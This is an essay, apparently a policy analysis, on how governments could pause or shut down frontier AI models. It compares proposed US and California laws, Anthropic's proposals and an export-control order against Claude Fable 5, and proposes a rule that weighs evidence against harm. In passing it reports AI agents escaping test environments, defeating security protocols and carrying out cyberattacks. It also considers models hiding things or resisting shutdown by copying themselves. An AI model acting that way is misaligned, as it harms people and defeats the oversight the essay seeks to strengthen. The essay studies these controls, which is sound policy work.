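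Incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. The exclusion makes sense, because a company that could be shut down over faults it found in its own tests would have a reason to test less. But some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began as tests, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that an attack falls outside the exclusion once the agents have left that environment. The company could answer that the whole episode was "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and a judge could accept either argument.

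Models that a company uses only internally raise a similar problem. The bill applies to a company that operates a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, makes "such technology" available to others, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, the bill excludes internal models and every new model in its first year, because a new model had no sales the year before. If it means systems of this kind in general, a company that sells one large model is covered for all of them. The second reading is more sensible, but the text is ambiguous. The Secretary could resolve the ambiguity in the regular updates that the bill requires to both definitions.

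A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company could then go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders. The maximum fine for disobeying is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more than that from a model might lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. The government would probably need a court injunction to stop a company determined to disobey.

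METR's finding would not trigger an order under this bill, because a faster pace of research is not an incident. The earliest sign that would count as an incident is probably a model caught hiding something, and nobody can be sure of catching a model doing that in a runaway loop.

### Acting on a risk

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House the same month. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations) if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". It would therefore cover training runs and internal models, which Lieu's bill may not cover.

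A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving weapons help that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition sets a minimum size for the harm but does not require that the harm has already happened.

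Obernolte's bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the harm itself does not have to be imminent. In *Brandenburg*, the lawless action did have to be. On a literal reading of the bill, a model that might escape in two years presents an imminent risk today. A judge might resist that reading because it makes the word "imminent" nearly redundant.

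The evidence needed rises with the length of the order. On a "preliminary determination", the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, but could not repeat it against the same conduct unless the facts were materially different. A longer, final order would need a written finding with its factual basis. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, so a six-month pause would take at least one renewal. Each renewal would need a new finding on the current facts but not new evidence, so an unchanged danger would be enough. This would keep an order from lapsing while the danger remains, but it would also let a government that justified the first order mainly by the size of the possible harm use the same justification every 90 days.

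A developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", but federal agencies already use that standard when they suspend contractors suspected of fraud. In 1972 the D.C. Circuit compared the standard for those suspensions to probable cause, which the judges in McCauliff's survey put at 45% on average.

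That makes the bill look like rule E, but the 45% would apply to whether a risk exists, not to whether the harm will happen. If a court decided that a 5% chance of disaster is "material", officials who were 45% sure that such a chance existed could act on an overall probability of about 2.3%, or a little more if they gave some weight to a smaller chance. If a chance of one in 1,000 were material, the figure would be about 0.045%. Judges would probably also find a small chance of a million deaths more material than the same chance of 51 injuries. The word "material" could thus let high stakes lower the proof required, and nothing in the bill shows how far.

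Under the bill, the Secretary would have to lift any part of an order that could be removed without leaving an imminent catastrophic risk. This comes close to a necessity test applied after the order is issued, though the bill does not explicitly require the Secretary to choose the mildest measure. An order could also cover only certain users or uses.

The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picked, would conduct the hearing. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A federal district court in Washington could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Anyone who willfully violated an order would face up to ten years in prison.

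Another part of the bill is much closer to rule S. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside evaluators to judge whether they had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, given "the probability and magnitude" of each. An evaluator who found a failure that posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The test has the weakness of rule S in reverse, because exaggerating the benefits makes a danger acceptable. A model with $10 trillion of expected benefits would pass despite a 9% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage.

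The Secretary probably could not justify pausing Anthropic's training based on METR's finding. Officials would still have to connect a doubled pace of research to a model evading control and killing more than 50 people. But they could order an additional outside assessment to monitor a significant change in risk.

### Leaving the trigger to evaluators and courts

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. Under its options for blocking unsafe models, a government agency could act if a developer had not completed or published the required evaluations, or if the outside evaluator was unqualified, not independent, or given too little time or access. The agency could also act if an evaluation found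 that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

Only the last of these is about danger. The others penalise a developer for failing to produce evidence, which gives it a reason to run good tests and allow evaluators access. The remedies range from fines to a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem, and in extreme cases include limits on models already in use. They do not include stopping a training run, although automated research is on Anthropic's own list of dangers.

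Anthropic listed three ways to stop an agency from overreaching. The agency could be required to sue instead of imposing remedies itself, with temporary measures or a fast-track procedure for urgent cases. It could be barred from acting on its own assessment of risk and limited to responding to the listed failures. It could also be required to hold all equally capable models to the same standards, with fast court review for developers that object. Anthropic did not choose among the three, and wrote that lawmakers could combine the remedies and safeguards in different ways and that there was much room for debate.

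Its draft AEGIS Act of October 2026 would require a court order, and would apply only where more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, were at issue. With a court order, a judge checks the evidence before the company bears the cost, whereas under both House bills the company bears the cost first. This need not cause much delay, because American judges can issue temporary orders within hours and a training run takes weeks or months, though it would take longer if the judge had to understand a model before ruling on it.

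The severity gate keeps officials from using emergency powers on small problems, but passing it doesn't show that a pause is worthwhile. On the invented ladder, even an inspection needs $2 billion of expected harm to be worth its cost, and a pause needs $60 billion. A harm just above $1 billion would pass the gate without justifying any of the four measures, even if it were certain.

Relying on evaluators also makes it important who picks and pays them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relations with the laboratories so that they keep getting work, according to CalMatters. To address this problem, Anthropic's framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. An agency that could not act on its own judgement would be powerless if the evaluator were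 lenient, and might be even if the evaluator were strict and honest. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, so the agency would have had no case against them on the listed grounds.

### California's emergency shutdown

On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with recommendations for new legislation. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and called for an evidence-based approach. His administration now recommends that the state be able to order a shutdown. The evidence had changed since the veto, and the recitals of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which began work on the report in September, refer to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and to AI agents, sometimes acting together, defeating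 security protocols.

Press accounts differ on how much evidence officials would need. Some say it must be "credible", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports that officials would need "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The wording would matter in court, because credible evidence is nearer to reasonable suspicion, which averaged 30% in McCauliff's survey, and compelling evidence is nearer to clear and convincing evidence, at 75%. On the invented ladder, a 30% threshold for moving from a pause to a shutdown is right if the harm would be about $2.2 trillion, and a 75% threshold is right if it would be about $870 billion. California's existing law counts a risk as catastrophic from $1 billion, so a legislature that used that definition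 would need the higher standard of proof, and arguably a higher gate too.

According to UA.News, the state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw it once the imminent danger had passed. An order would take effect at once and stay in force during court review, though a developer could ask a judge for a temporary injunction. The state's emergency services office would investigate after each order and update its guidance.

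Officials could act only after the developer had failed to. CalMatters describes a power to use when a company refuses to contain a system, and Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds cases where the company cannot, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. This condition protects careful companies and gives all companies a reason to act early. The state would also need evidence of both the danger and the company's failure to deal with it, so a company that says it is handling the problem could gain time even if it is wrong.

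To make the power usable, the report recommends that developers prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, including ways to halt training and disable autonomous agents. Independent specialists would test the procedures regularly to check that a model could not resist or copy itself to other servers. Companies would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours.

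The recommendations also include a power to cap "the development and use" of recursive self-improvement, according to the governor's release, reprinted by Random Lengths News. Only this proposal directly targets the danger METR was investigating. Al Bayan reports that the state could restrict automated research if it carried catastrophic risk, and mentions no requirement that the risk be imminent. A legislature would still have to define recursive self-improvement. Every large laboratory is already doing it under the loosest definition. The governor's release defines it as happening without any human input, so a cap using that definition would apply only after the development it was meant to prevent had occurred.

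A limit on the computing power a company uses for automated research would be easier to measure, and CalMatters reports that developers would have to disclose that figure. Cunningham and his colleagues lacked this number, among others, when they tried to work out whether the loop could sustain itself, so the disclosure rule might do more to help estimate p than the cap would to limit the harm.

None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, 2026, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, told CalMatters that he would move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Obernolte's bill might then interfere, because it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Those duties make up much of California's plan, but the bill does not list state shutdown orders among the measures it would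 block. Anthropic's framework opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures.

### The order on Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was disabling access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government had ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written while the order was in force, notes that this included foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, including US nationals, presumably because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality. The government lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days.

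The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Because media reports attributed it to the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, Just Security thinks it probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity the department finds *may* involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. It was also doubtful that the law reached this far, because the department had advised since 2009 that renting out computing capacity over the internet is not in itself an export.

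Anthropic gave the only public account of the evidence. It said the government was worried about reported jailbreaks, or ways of bypassing the models' safety controls. It called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models shared them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing them down, but the government could have responded by describing the threat in general terms, as Just Security argued it should.

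If Anthropic was right that other models had the same weakness, the order could have achieved very little, because anyone it stopped could have used one of those instead. Suppose the withdrawal cost $1 billion and the harm at stake was $100 billion. If the order would have prevented half of that harm, it was worth its cost as long as the harm was at least 2% likely, but if it would have prevented only 1%, the harm had to be certain.

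There is still a reasonable case for the order. A working jailbreak can spread online within hours, and publishing the details would have told attackers what to try. The order was temporary, the government did lift it, and officials may have had intelligence that nobody outside government has seen. If the danger was a biological weapon, even a low probability of one would justify a few weeks without two models.

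The case against the order is stronger, based on what is publicly known. Nationality is a poor guide to danger, since an American could misuse a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner. Nobody explained why the order covered Anthropic and not its competitors. Some people suspected retaliation, because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Just Security could not say whether retaliation was the reason, and secrecy made it impossible to rule out. The order also gives a company in this position a reason to look for fewer jailbreaks, since it could lose its newest products if one becomes known. In Britain, the reasoning in *Bank Mellat* would have given Anthropic a strong argument, since the government singled it out without an explanation.

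American courts offered less recourse, because Congress exempted decisions under the export law from the ordinary judicial review of agencies. Anthropic could not have challenged the order merely as arbitrary. It would have needed a constitutional claim or an argument that the department had acted entirely outside its powers.

The order followed neither rule. Its likely legal trigger resembles rule S, because it combines a very grave harm with the word "may". But rule S also requires an estimate of the harm's probability and a comparison with the cost, and no official has shown either. Rule E would have required a threshold that the evidence met, and nobody outside the government knows whether there was such a threshold.

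Obernolte's bill would block a repeat of the Fable 5 order in some cases. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency procedure, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. The government might still get around the bill by giving a different reason, such as ordinary espionage.

### Objections to shutdown powers

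Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for years that people should be free to build new technology without asking permission. He thinks governments should deal with harms as they appear, using existing tools such as product recalls, liability lawsuits and consumer protection law. In his view, planning around hypothetical disasters mostly prevents benefits that nobody has thought of yet. His position amounts to a demanding version of rule E for the whole ladder.

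Existing law can do a good deal. In the same week as Newsom's report, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. But a lawsuit comes after the attack, and no company could compensate for the harms that most worry supporters of shutdown powers. Thierer's approach is persuasive for dangers that start small and give warning. For dangers that don't, its only good defense is that they may not exist.

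Another objection is that an attacker could take control of a company's shutdown system, or an official could misuse it, and cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on the model. Lieu's bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and ways of moving customers to a backup. The added risk is probably small for models that run on a company's own servers, since Anthropic was already able to turn off Fable 5 for all its customers in June.

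The switch works worst on models that others have copied. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that a model already running on independent servers is hard to disable. An order may therefore do a lot against a company that keeps its model to itself but almost nothing against one that has published it. Officials should set e accordingly, but none of the proposals requires them to estimate it.

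People who fear political abuse can cite the Fable 5 order, because the government did not have to give a reason publicly. But the order also weakens their case against legislation. If the export law allows what happened in June, the federal government already has a shutdown power with vaguer evidence requirements and less review than any of the bills would impose, and rejecting the bills would leave that power in place.

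### The triggers compared

| Instrument | Evidence needed | Harm needed | Does the measure scale? | Who decides | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 90 to 92 (in force) | "Reason to suspect" for a scientists' alert, none for document requests | Systemic risk for alerts, none for compliance checks | Documents first, then tests | European Commission | EU courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | "Serious and substantiated concern" for safeguards, no stated level for a recall | Systemic risk for safeguards, with no figure | Yes, but a recall has the looser trigger | European Commission | EU courts |
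| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A finding that an incident has occurred | Ten deaths or $100 million for one kind of incident, no minimum for the other three | Must be proportionate to the incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order (bill) | Preliminary determination, with "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Can be partial, and unneeded parts must end | Secretary of Commerce | The department, and courts on constitutional claims only |
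| FRONTIER Act, final order (bill) | Written finding with its factual basis | Same as for a provisional order | Same as for a provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | Federal district court, then the D.C. Circuit |
| Anthropic's June framework (proposal) | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or an evaluation that finds significant risk | Catastrophic harm for the last ground only | Fines, then release bans, then limits on models in use | An agency, or a court in one option | Courts |
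| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's draft) | Enough to obtain a court order | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Depends on the court's order | A court | Higher courts |
| California's report (proposal) | "Credible" or "compelling", depending on the press account | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing control | Least restrictive measure, with full shutdown last | State officials, if the developer fails to act | Courts, with the order in force meanwhile |
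| Fable 5 order (June 12 to 30, 2026) | Unpublished, probably that an activity "may" involve weapons of mass destruction | Mass destruction, if the export law was the basis | No sign of it | Commerce Department, according to media reports | Courts, on very narrow grounds |

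## Building a rule that uses both evidence and stakes

Most of these instruments treat evidence and harm separately, and their drafters rarely explained how one should affect the other. American judges combine the two when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that preserves the status quo until trial. The judge has to decide before all the evidence is in, and a wrong decision either way could do serious damage.

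### Injunctions and the sliding scale

The best-known formula for these decisions comes from a dispute about surgical staplers. In June 1985 Hospital Products, a small manufacturer close to insolvency, told dealers that American Hospital Supply was no longer its distributor. The distributor sued and won a preliminary injunction that kept the contract going. Upholding it on appeal, Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that a judge should choose the course that minimises the costs of being mistaken. That means granting the injunction only if

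P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd.

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The condition is equivalent to P > Hd ÷ (Hp + Hd), where the right-hand side is the break-even probability behind *Addington*. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning should get the injunction only if refusing it would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as granting it.

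Posner called this a procedural counterpart to Learned Hand's formula and said it only restated the factors that judges already considered. An earlier ruling by the same court had described those factors as a sliding scale, on which a plaintiff who is more likely to win needs less of an advantage in the balance of harms. Judge Luther Swygert, dissenting, pointed out that the majority never put a number on any of its variables, and predicted that lawyers would "dust off their calculators". He had a point, since Posner could describe the distributor's threatened loss only as "substantial". The formula shows which quantities matter and how to weigh them against each other, but someone still has to estimate them.

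P also differs from the ladder's p, because P is the chance that the plaintiff is legally in the right and p is the chance that a danger is real. Judges consider the likelihood of harm separately, and the Supreme Court has set a minimum for it. Environmental groups had asked for limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, saying that it injured whales and dolphins. The lower courts reasoned that because the groups had a strong case, they needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Chief Justice Roberts (2008), in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, rejected that standard as too lenient and wrote that plaintiffs must show that irreparable harm is *likely*, however strong the rest of their case. He added that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the animals anyway.

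Lawyers still argue about how much of the sliding scale survived. Akin Gump's *United States Supreme Court Tightens Standard for Preliminary and Permanent Injunctions* (2008), a law firm's note written a month later, reads the decision as rejecting the scale that the lower courts had used. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought judges could still grant an injunction on a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff was very likely to win. Federal appeals courts have since divided, and some require likely harm but still let a large imbalance of harms make up for a weaker legal case.

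A requirement to show that harm is at least likely would rule out most pauses of AI training, but it might not apply to them. Roberts noted that the Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years, and that this was not a new activity with completely unknown effects. Training a much more capable model is closer to being a new activity of that kind. The requirement also binds only the side that asks a court for help, so who has to meet it depends partly on whether a pause takes a court order or an agency order. If a government had to sue before pausing a run, it would have to show likely harm. If it could issue the order itself, the developer would be the one asking for an injunction, and judges would probably defer to security officials' predictions as Roberts deferred to the Navy's.

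### Short holds on thin evidence

When even a preliminary injunction would come too late, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order, sometimes without hearing the other side. To get an order without that hearing, the applicant must show under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that immediate and irreparable injury will happen before the other side can be heard. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for a similar period for good cause. The judge must also hold the injunction hearing as soon as possible, and dissolve the order if the party that obtained it does not go ahead with its request for an injunction.

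Judges apply much the same tests to temporary restraining orders and preliminary injunctions, so the threshold for a restraining order is not really lower. The weight of the evidence differs, because a judge deciding on a restraining order may have only one side's sworn statements, whereas by the injunction stage both sides have had a chance to present evidence and challenge each other's.

Even a short order can do permanent damage. In the stapler case, the trial judge issued a restraining order on June 19, 1985, and made the distributor post a $5 million bond to cover the manufacturer's losses if the order proved mistaken. He thought the bond could prevent disaster until the hearing two weeks later. According to Swygert, the manufacturer, Hospital Products, then dismissed its employees, and by June 25 it was in receivership. The trial judge believed that it was already on the brink of insolvency,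 so the order may not have been the cause. Still, a 14-day pause that would barely affect a large AI laboratory could put a start-up with one product out of business. Federal agencies do not have to post bonds, so a legislature that wanted to compensate developers for mistaken holds would have to provide the money itself.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can hold food in a warehouse without going to court. Under a 2002 bioterrorism law, it needed credible evidence that the food threatened death or serious harm to health, as FDA's *Administrative Detention of Food for Human or Animal Consumption* (2004) explains. In 2011 Congress lowered the standard of evidence to a "reason to believe" and removed the requirement of serious harm, so the food need only be adulterated or misbranded. RAPS's *New FDA Compliance Guide* points out that the agency can now detain food that would not hurt anyone.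 Carvajal's *FDA Updates Guidance on Administrative Detention of Food* (2011) reports the agency's first seizure of food detained under the lower standard.

The limits on the detention power make its low standard easier to accept. The U.S. Code requires a district director or someone more senior to approve each detention. A detention lasts up to 20 days, or 30 if the agency needs the time to go to court, and it ends if the owner appeals and the agency does not rule within five days. Mandatory recalls are harsher and have stricter requirements. The agency must find a reasonable probability that the food is adulterated or contains an undeclared allergen, and that it will cause serious illness or death. The agency must first invite the company to recall the food voluntarily, and only the head of the agency can order a recall.

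| Measure | Evidence needed | Harm needed | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining order without notice | Sworn facts from one side | Immediate and irreparable | Judge | 14 days, with a similar extension for good cause |
| Preliminary injunction | Harm is likely, after notice to the other side | Irreparable | Judge | Until the trial ends |
| FDA detention, 2002 law | Credible evidence | Serious illness or death | District director or above | 20 days, at most 30 |
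| FDA detention, since 2011 | Reason to believe | None | District director or above | 20 days, at most 30 |
| FDA recall | Reasonable probability | Serious illness or death | Head of the agency | None fixed |

Food is an easier case than AI. A company usually loses some stock in a detention, and a laboratory can often test a sample within days. But the pattern is useful in that measures based on weaker evidence end sooner.

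### Six steps

A combined rule for AI could work in this order:

1. **Severity gate.** Officials show that the harm at issue is large enough for the power to apply at all.
2. **Evidence floor.** They show that p is at least the minimum for the rung, whatever the size of the harm.
3. **Choice among rungs.** They compare the total expected cost of each rung, using a value of L no higher than a cap set in the statute.
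4. **Least intrusive version.** They narrow the chosen measure as far as they can while it still does its job, for example by pausing one run instead of two.
5. **Decision-maker.** A more senior official or a judge has to approve the harsher rungs.
6. **Expiry.** The measure ends on a fixed date unless the evidence has become strong enough to meet a higher floor.

The floors below are invented, like the costs on the ladder. Pulling a widely used model from sale counts as rung 3 here.

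| Rung | Floor to start | Floor to continue | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inspection | None | None | Agency staff |
| 2. Safeguards or release limits | 1% | 1% | Head of the agency |
| 3. Pause of named runs | 5%, for 14 days | 30% | Head of the agency to start, a judge to continue |
| 4. Shutdown | 50% | 50% | Judge |

On the invented ladder, a pause requires $60 billion of expected harm, so step 3 already rules out a pause over any smaller harm. A severity gate set at $60 billion would therefore block nothing that an honest calculation allows. It would still help a judge throw out a weak case early, because a judge can often check, without estimating p, whether a harm of that size is at issue.

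### One run through the rule

Suppose p is 8% based on the evidence about a runaway research loop, and officials believe L is enormous but the cap limits it to $10 trillion. The table shows the total expected cost of each rung at 8% and at two other values of p that might result from an inspection. The lowest total in each column is in bold.

| Rung | p = 8% | p = 2% | p = 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
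| 0. Nothing | $800bn | $200bn | $3,500bn |
| 1. Inspection | $760bn | $190bn | $3,325bn |
| 2. Safeguards or release limits | $562bn | $142bn | $2,452bn |
| 3. Pause of named runs | $340bn | **$100bn** | $1,420bn |
| 4. Shutdown | **$310bn** | $190bn | **$850bn** |
| What the combined rule allows | 14-day pause | Release limits | Longer pause |

At 8%, the formula's result is a shutdown, but a shutdown requires at least 50%. A pause requires only 5%, so the head of the agency orders one for 14 days and sends in inspectors. The pause costs about $1.5 billion, a proportional share of the $20 billion cost for six months.

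If the inspectors' findings lower p to 2%, the pause ends, because continuing it requires a p of at least 30%. Officials then use release limits instead. If the findings raise p to 35%, a judge can let the pause continue but cannot close the company.

The floors override the formula in all three columns. If the harm would be $10 trillion, choosing release limits over a pause costs an extra $42 billion at 2%, and choosing a pause over a shutdown costs an extra $30 billion at 8% and $570 billion at 35%. But if the harm would be $1 trillion, the combined rule gives the best option in every column. At 8%, for example, the pause totals $52 billion, compared with $58 billion for release limits and $166 billion for the shutdown.

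A cap of $1 trillion would have led to the same three choices without any floors. The floors make a difference when p is between 6% and 30%, where the cap alone would let officials continue a pause for as long as they liked, but the floors end it after two weeks.

Inspectors can work while a training run continues, so the short pause is justified only if the run might finish, or the model might do damage, before they report. A government that expects neither should start with the inspection alone, which the rule permits at any value of p.

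The example also shows how to check the officials' estimates. If 8% is an honest estimate and the inspection can only change it to 2% or 35%, the result should be 35% about 18% of the time, because only that mix averages 8%. Suppose an agency has started 30 pauses at around 8% and no inspection has produced a figure above 2%. With honest estimates, that would happen by chance less than once in 300 times, so the agency is almost certainly exaggerating its starting estimates.

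### What reformers proposed after the Fable 5 order

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) recommends several of these steps in response to the June order. It asks the Commerce Department to publish its criteria for restricting a model, including how it distinguishes a bug that a company can patch from a national emergency. The department could act only on a written finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that already tests frontier models. The government could suspend public access to a model only after a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". Congressional committees would receive that finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

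Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, focuses on milder measures. She wants the government to tell the company about a jailbreak in confidence, set a deadline for fixing it, and escalate only if the fix fails. Even then, she thinks officials should try steps short of a full shutdown, such as blocking the specific behaviour or limiting access to approved customers. She points out that the June dispute ended that way for Mythos 5, which returned only for about 100 vetted American institutions.

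| Step | Atlantic Council | Maldonado |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity gate | Public line between a patchable bug and an emergency | Standard severity ratings for jailbreaks |
| 2. Evidence floor | Written finding of broad, ongoing harm | Written notice and a set standard of evidence |
| 3. Choice among rungs | No equivalent | Proof that the ability is not already available elsewhere |
| 4. Least intrusive version | Appeals that can narrow an order | Time to fix, then partial limits |
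| 5. Decision-maker | Technical body makes the finding, Commerce enforces it | Appeals, with no change in who decides |
| 6. Expiry | 30 days, renewable on new evidence | Defined timelines, with no set limit |

Neither proposal includes a cap on the stakes or an estimate of probability. Maldonado's demand for proof that a dangerous ability is not already available elsewhere comes closest to the calculation in step 3, because it concerns whether a restriction would work, which was also in doubt for the June order.

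The Atlantic Council's test is stricter, and probably too strict. A newly discovered jailbreak that no criminal has used yet is not an ongoing harm, and neither is a training run that might get out of control next month. The council writes that its rules would not stop the government from acting on a genuine threat, but they would stop it from acting on one that has not begun to do damage. Maldonado's confidential warning would work well for a jailbreak, which a company can often patch, but officials would soon reach the harder steps with a research loop, which can't be patched.

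Under the combined rule, the June order would have required a published estimate that p was at least 5%. It would also have lapsed on June 26, four days before the government lifted it, unless a judge had agreed that the evidence had reached 30%.

### How the rule could fail

An agency can get around a time limit by issuing the same order again. American securities law lets the Securities and Exchange Commission suspend trading in a stock without a hearing "for a period not exceeding ten days". From April 1975 to May 1976 the commission issued 37 of these orders in a row against Canadian Javelin, a company whose stock was allegedly being manipulated. It argued that it reconsidered the public interest every ten days. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that the limit applied to each set of circumstances, so the commission could not order another suspension over the same scheme.

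The ruling came two years after the last suspension had ended. The commission had argued that the lawsuit might be moot, and the justices heard it partly because orders this short always expire before a court can review them. A statute on AI should therefore apply the 14-day limit to the facts behind an order, so that a new order requires new facts, as the FRONTIER Act does for its provisional orders. Officials could still call some minor discovery a new fact, since a training run produces new data every day. A sign of this would be a company that spends months under short orders while the official estimate of p hardly changes.

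Developers can also try to keep the evidence below the floor by giving inspectors slow or partial access, since they have to hold p under 30% for only 14 days. Suppose full access would have raised the estimate from 8% to 35%, but partial access raises it only to 20%. The pause then ends even though the estimate has more than doubled. Extending the pause for as long as the developer withholds access would remove much of the incentive to withhold it. Both reform proposals also warn that companies may stop volunteering information if it can lead to a shutdown. To address this, the Atlantic Council argues that the thresholds for reviewing a model should not depend on what companies choose to share.

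Both kinds of manipulation would show up in the record. If many estimates fall just above 5%, officials are probably rounding up to get their pauses. If many fall just below 30% at the end of the 14 days, developers may be controlling what inspectors see.

The cap on L will be a political choice, because nobody can derive it from data. Raising it from $10 trillion to $100 trillion would change nothing in the worked example, since the floors already block the harsher measures, but lowering it could rule out measures that the floors allow. At p = 8%, a pause beats release limits only if L is at least $750 billion, so an industry that persuaded legislators to set the cap at $500 billion would end pauses at that level of evidence without any change to the floors. A cap of $1 trillion would rule out shutdowns until p reached 65%, although the statute allows them from 50%. Voters would notice a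 change to a floor much sooner than a change to the cap. A legislature could at least require an independent body to publish the reasoning behind the cap and review it on a fixed schedule. If the cap changed after an election without a new estimate of the harm, that would be a sign that the change was political.

The most likely failure is that two weeks is too short to learn anything. METR spent about eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, and still could not say whether the research loop would sustain itself. If inspectors learn nothing in 14 days, p stays at 8%, the pause lapses and the run resumes. The government's delay will have cost the company $1.5 billion. If an agency's estimates are usually the same at the end of a pause as at the start, it has this problem.

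Extending the hold to eleven weeks would cost about $8.5 billion on the same assumptions, and a small company might not survive it. Having inspectors in place before any emergency would be cheaper. Rung 1 has no floor, so inspectors could already know the developer's systems and need the 14 days only to run a test they had prepared. A legislature could then allow one extension if the inspectors name the unfinished test and the date it will end. Similarly, the FDA gets its extra ten days only if it needs them to take the case to court.
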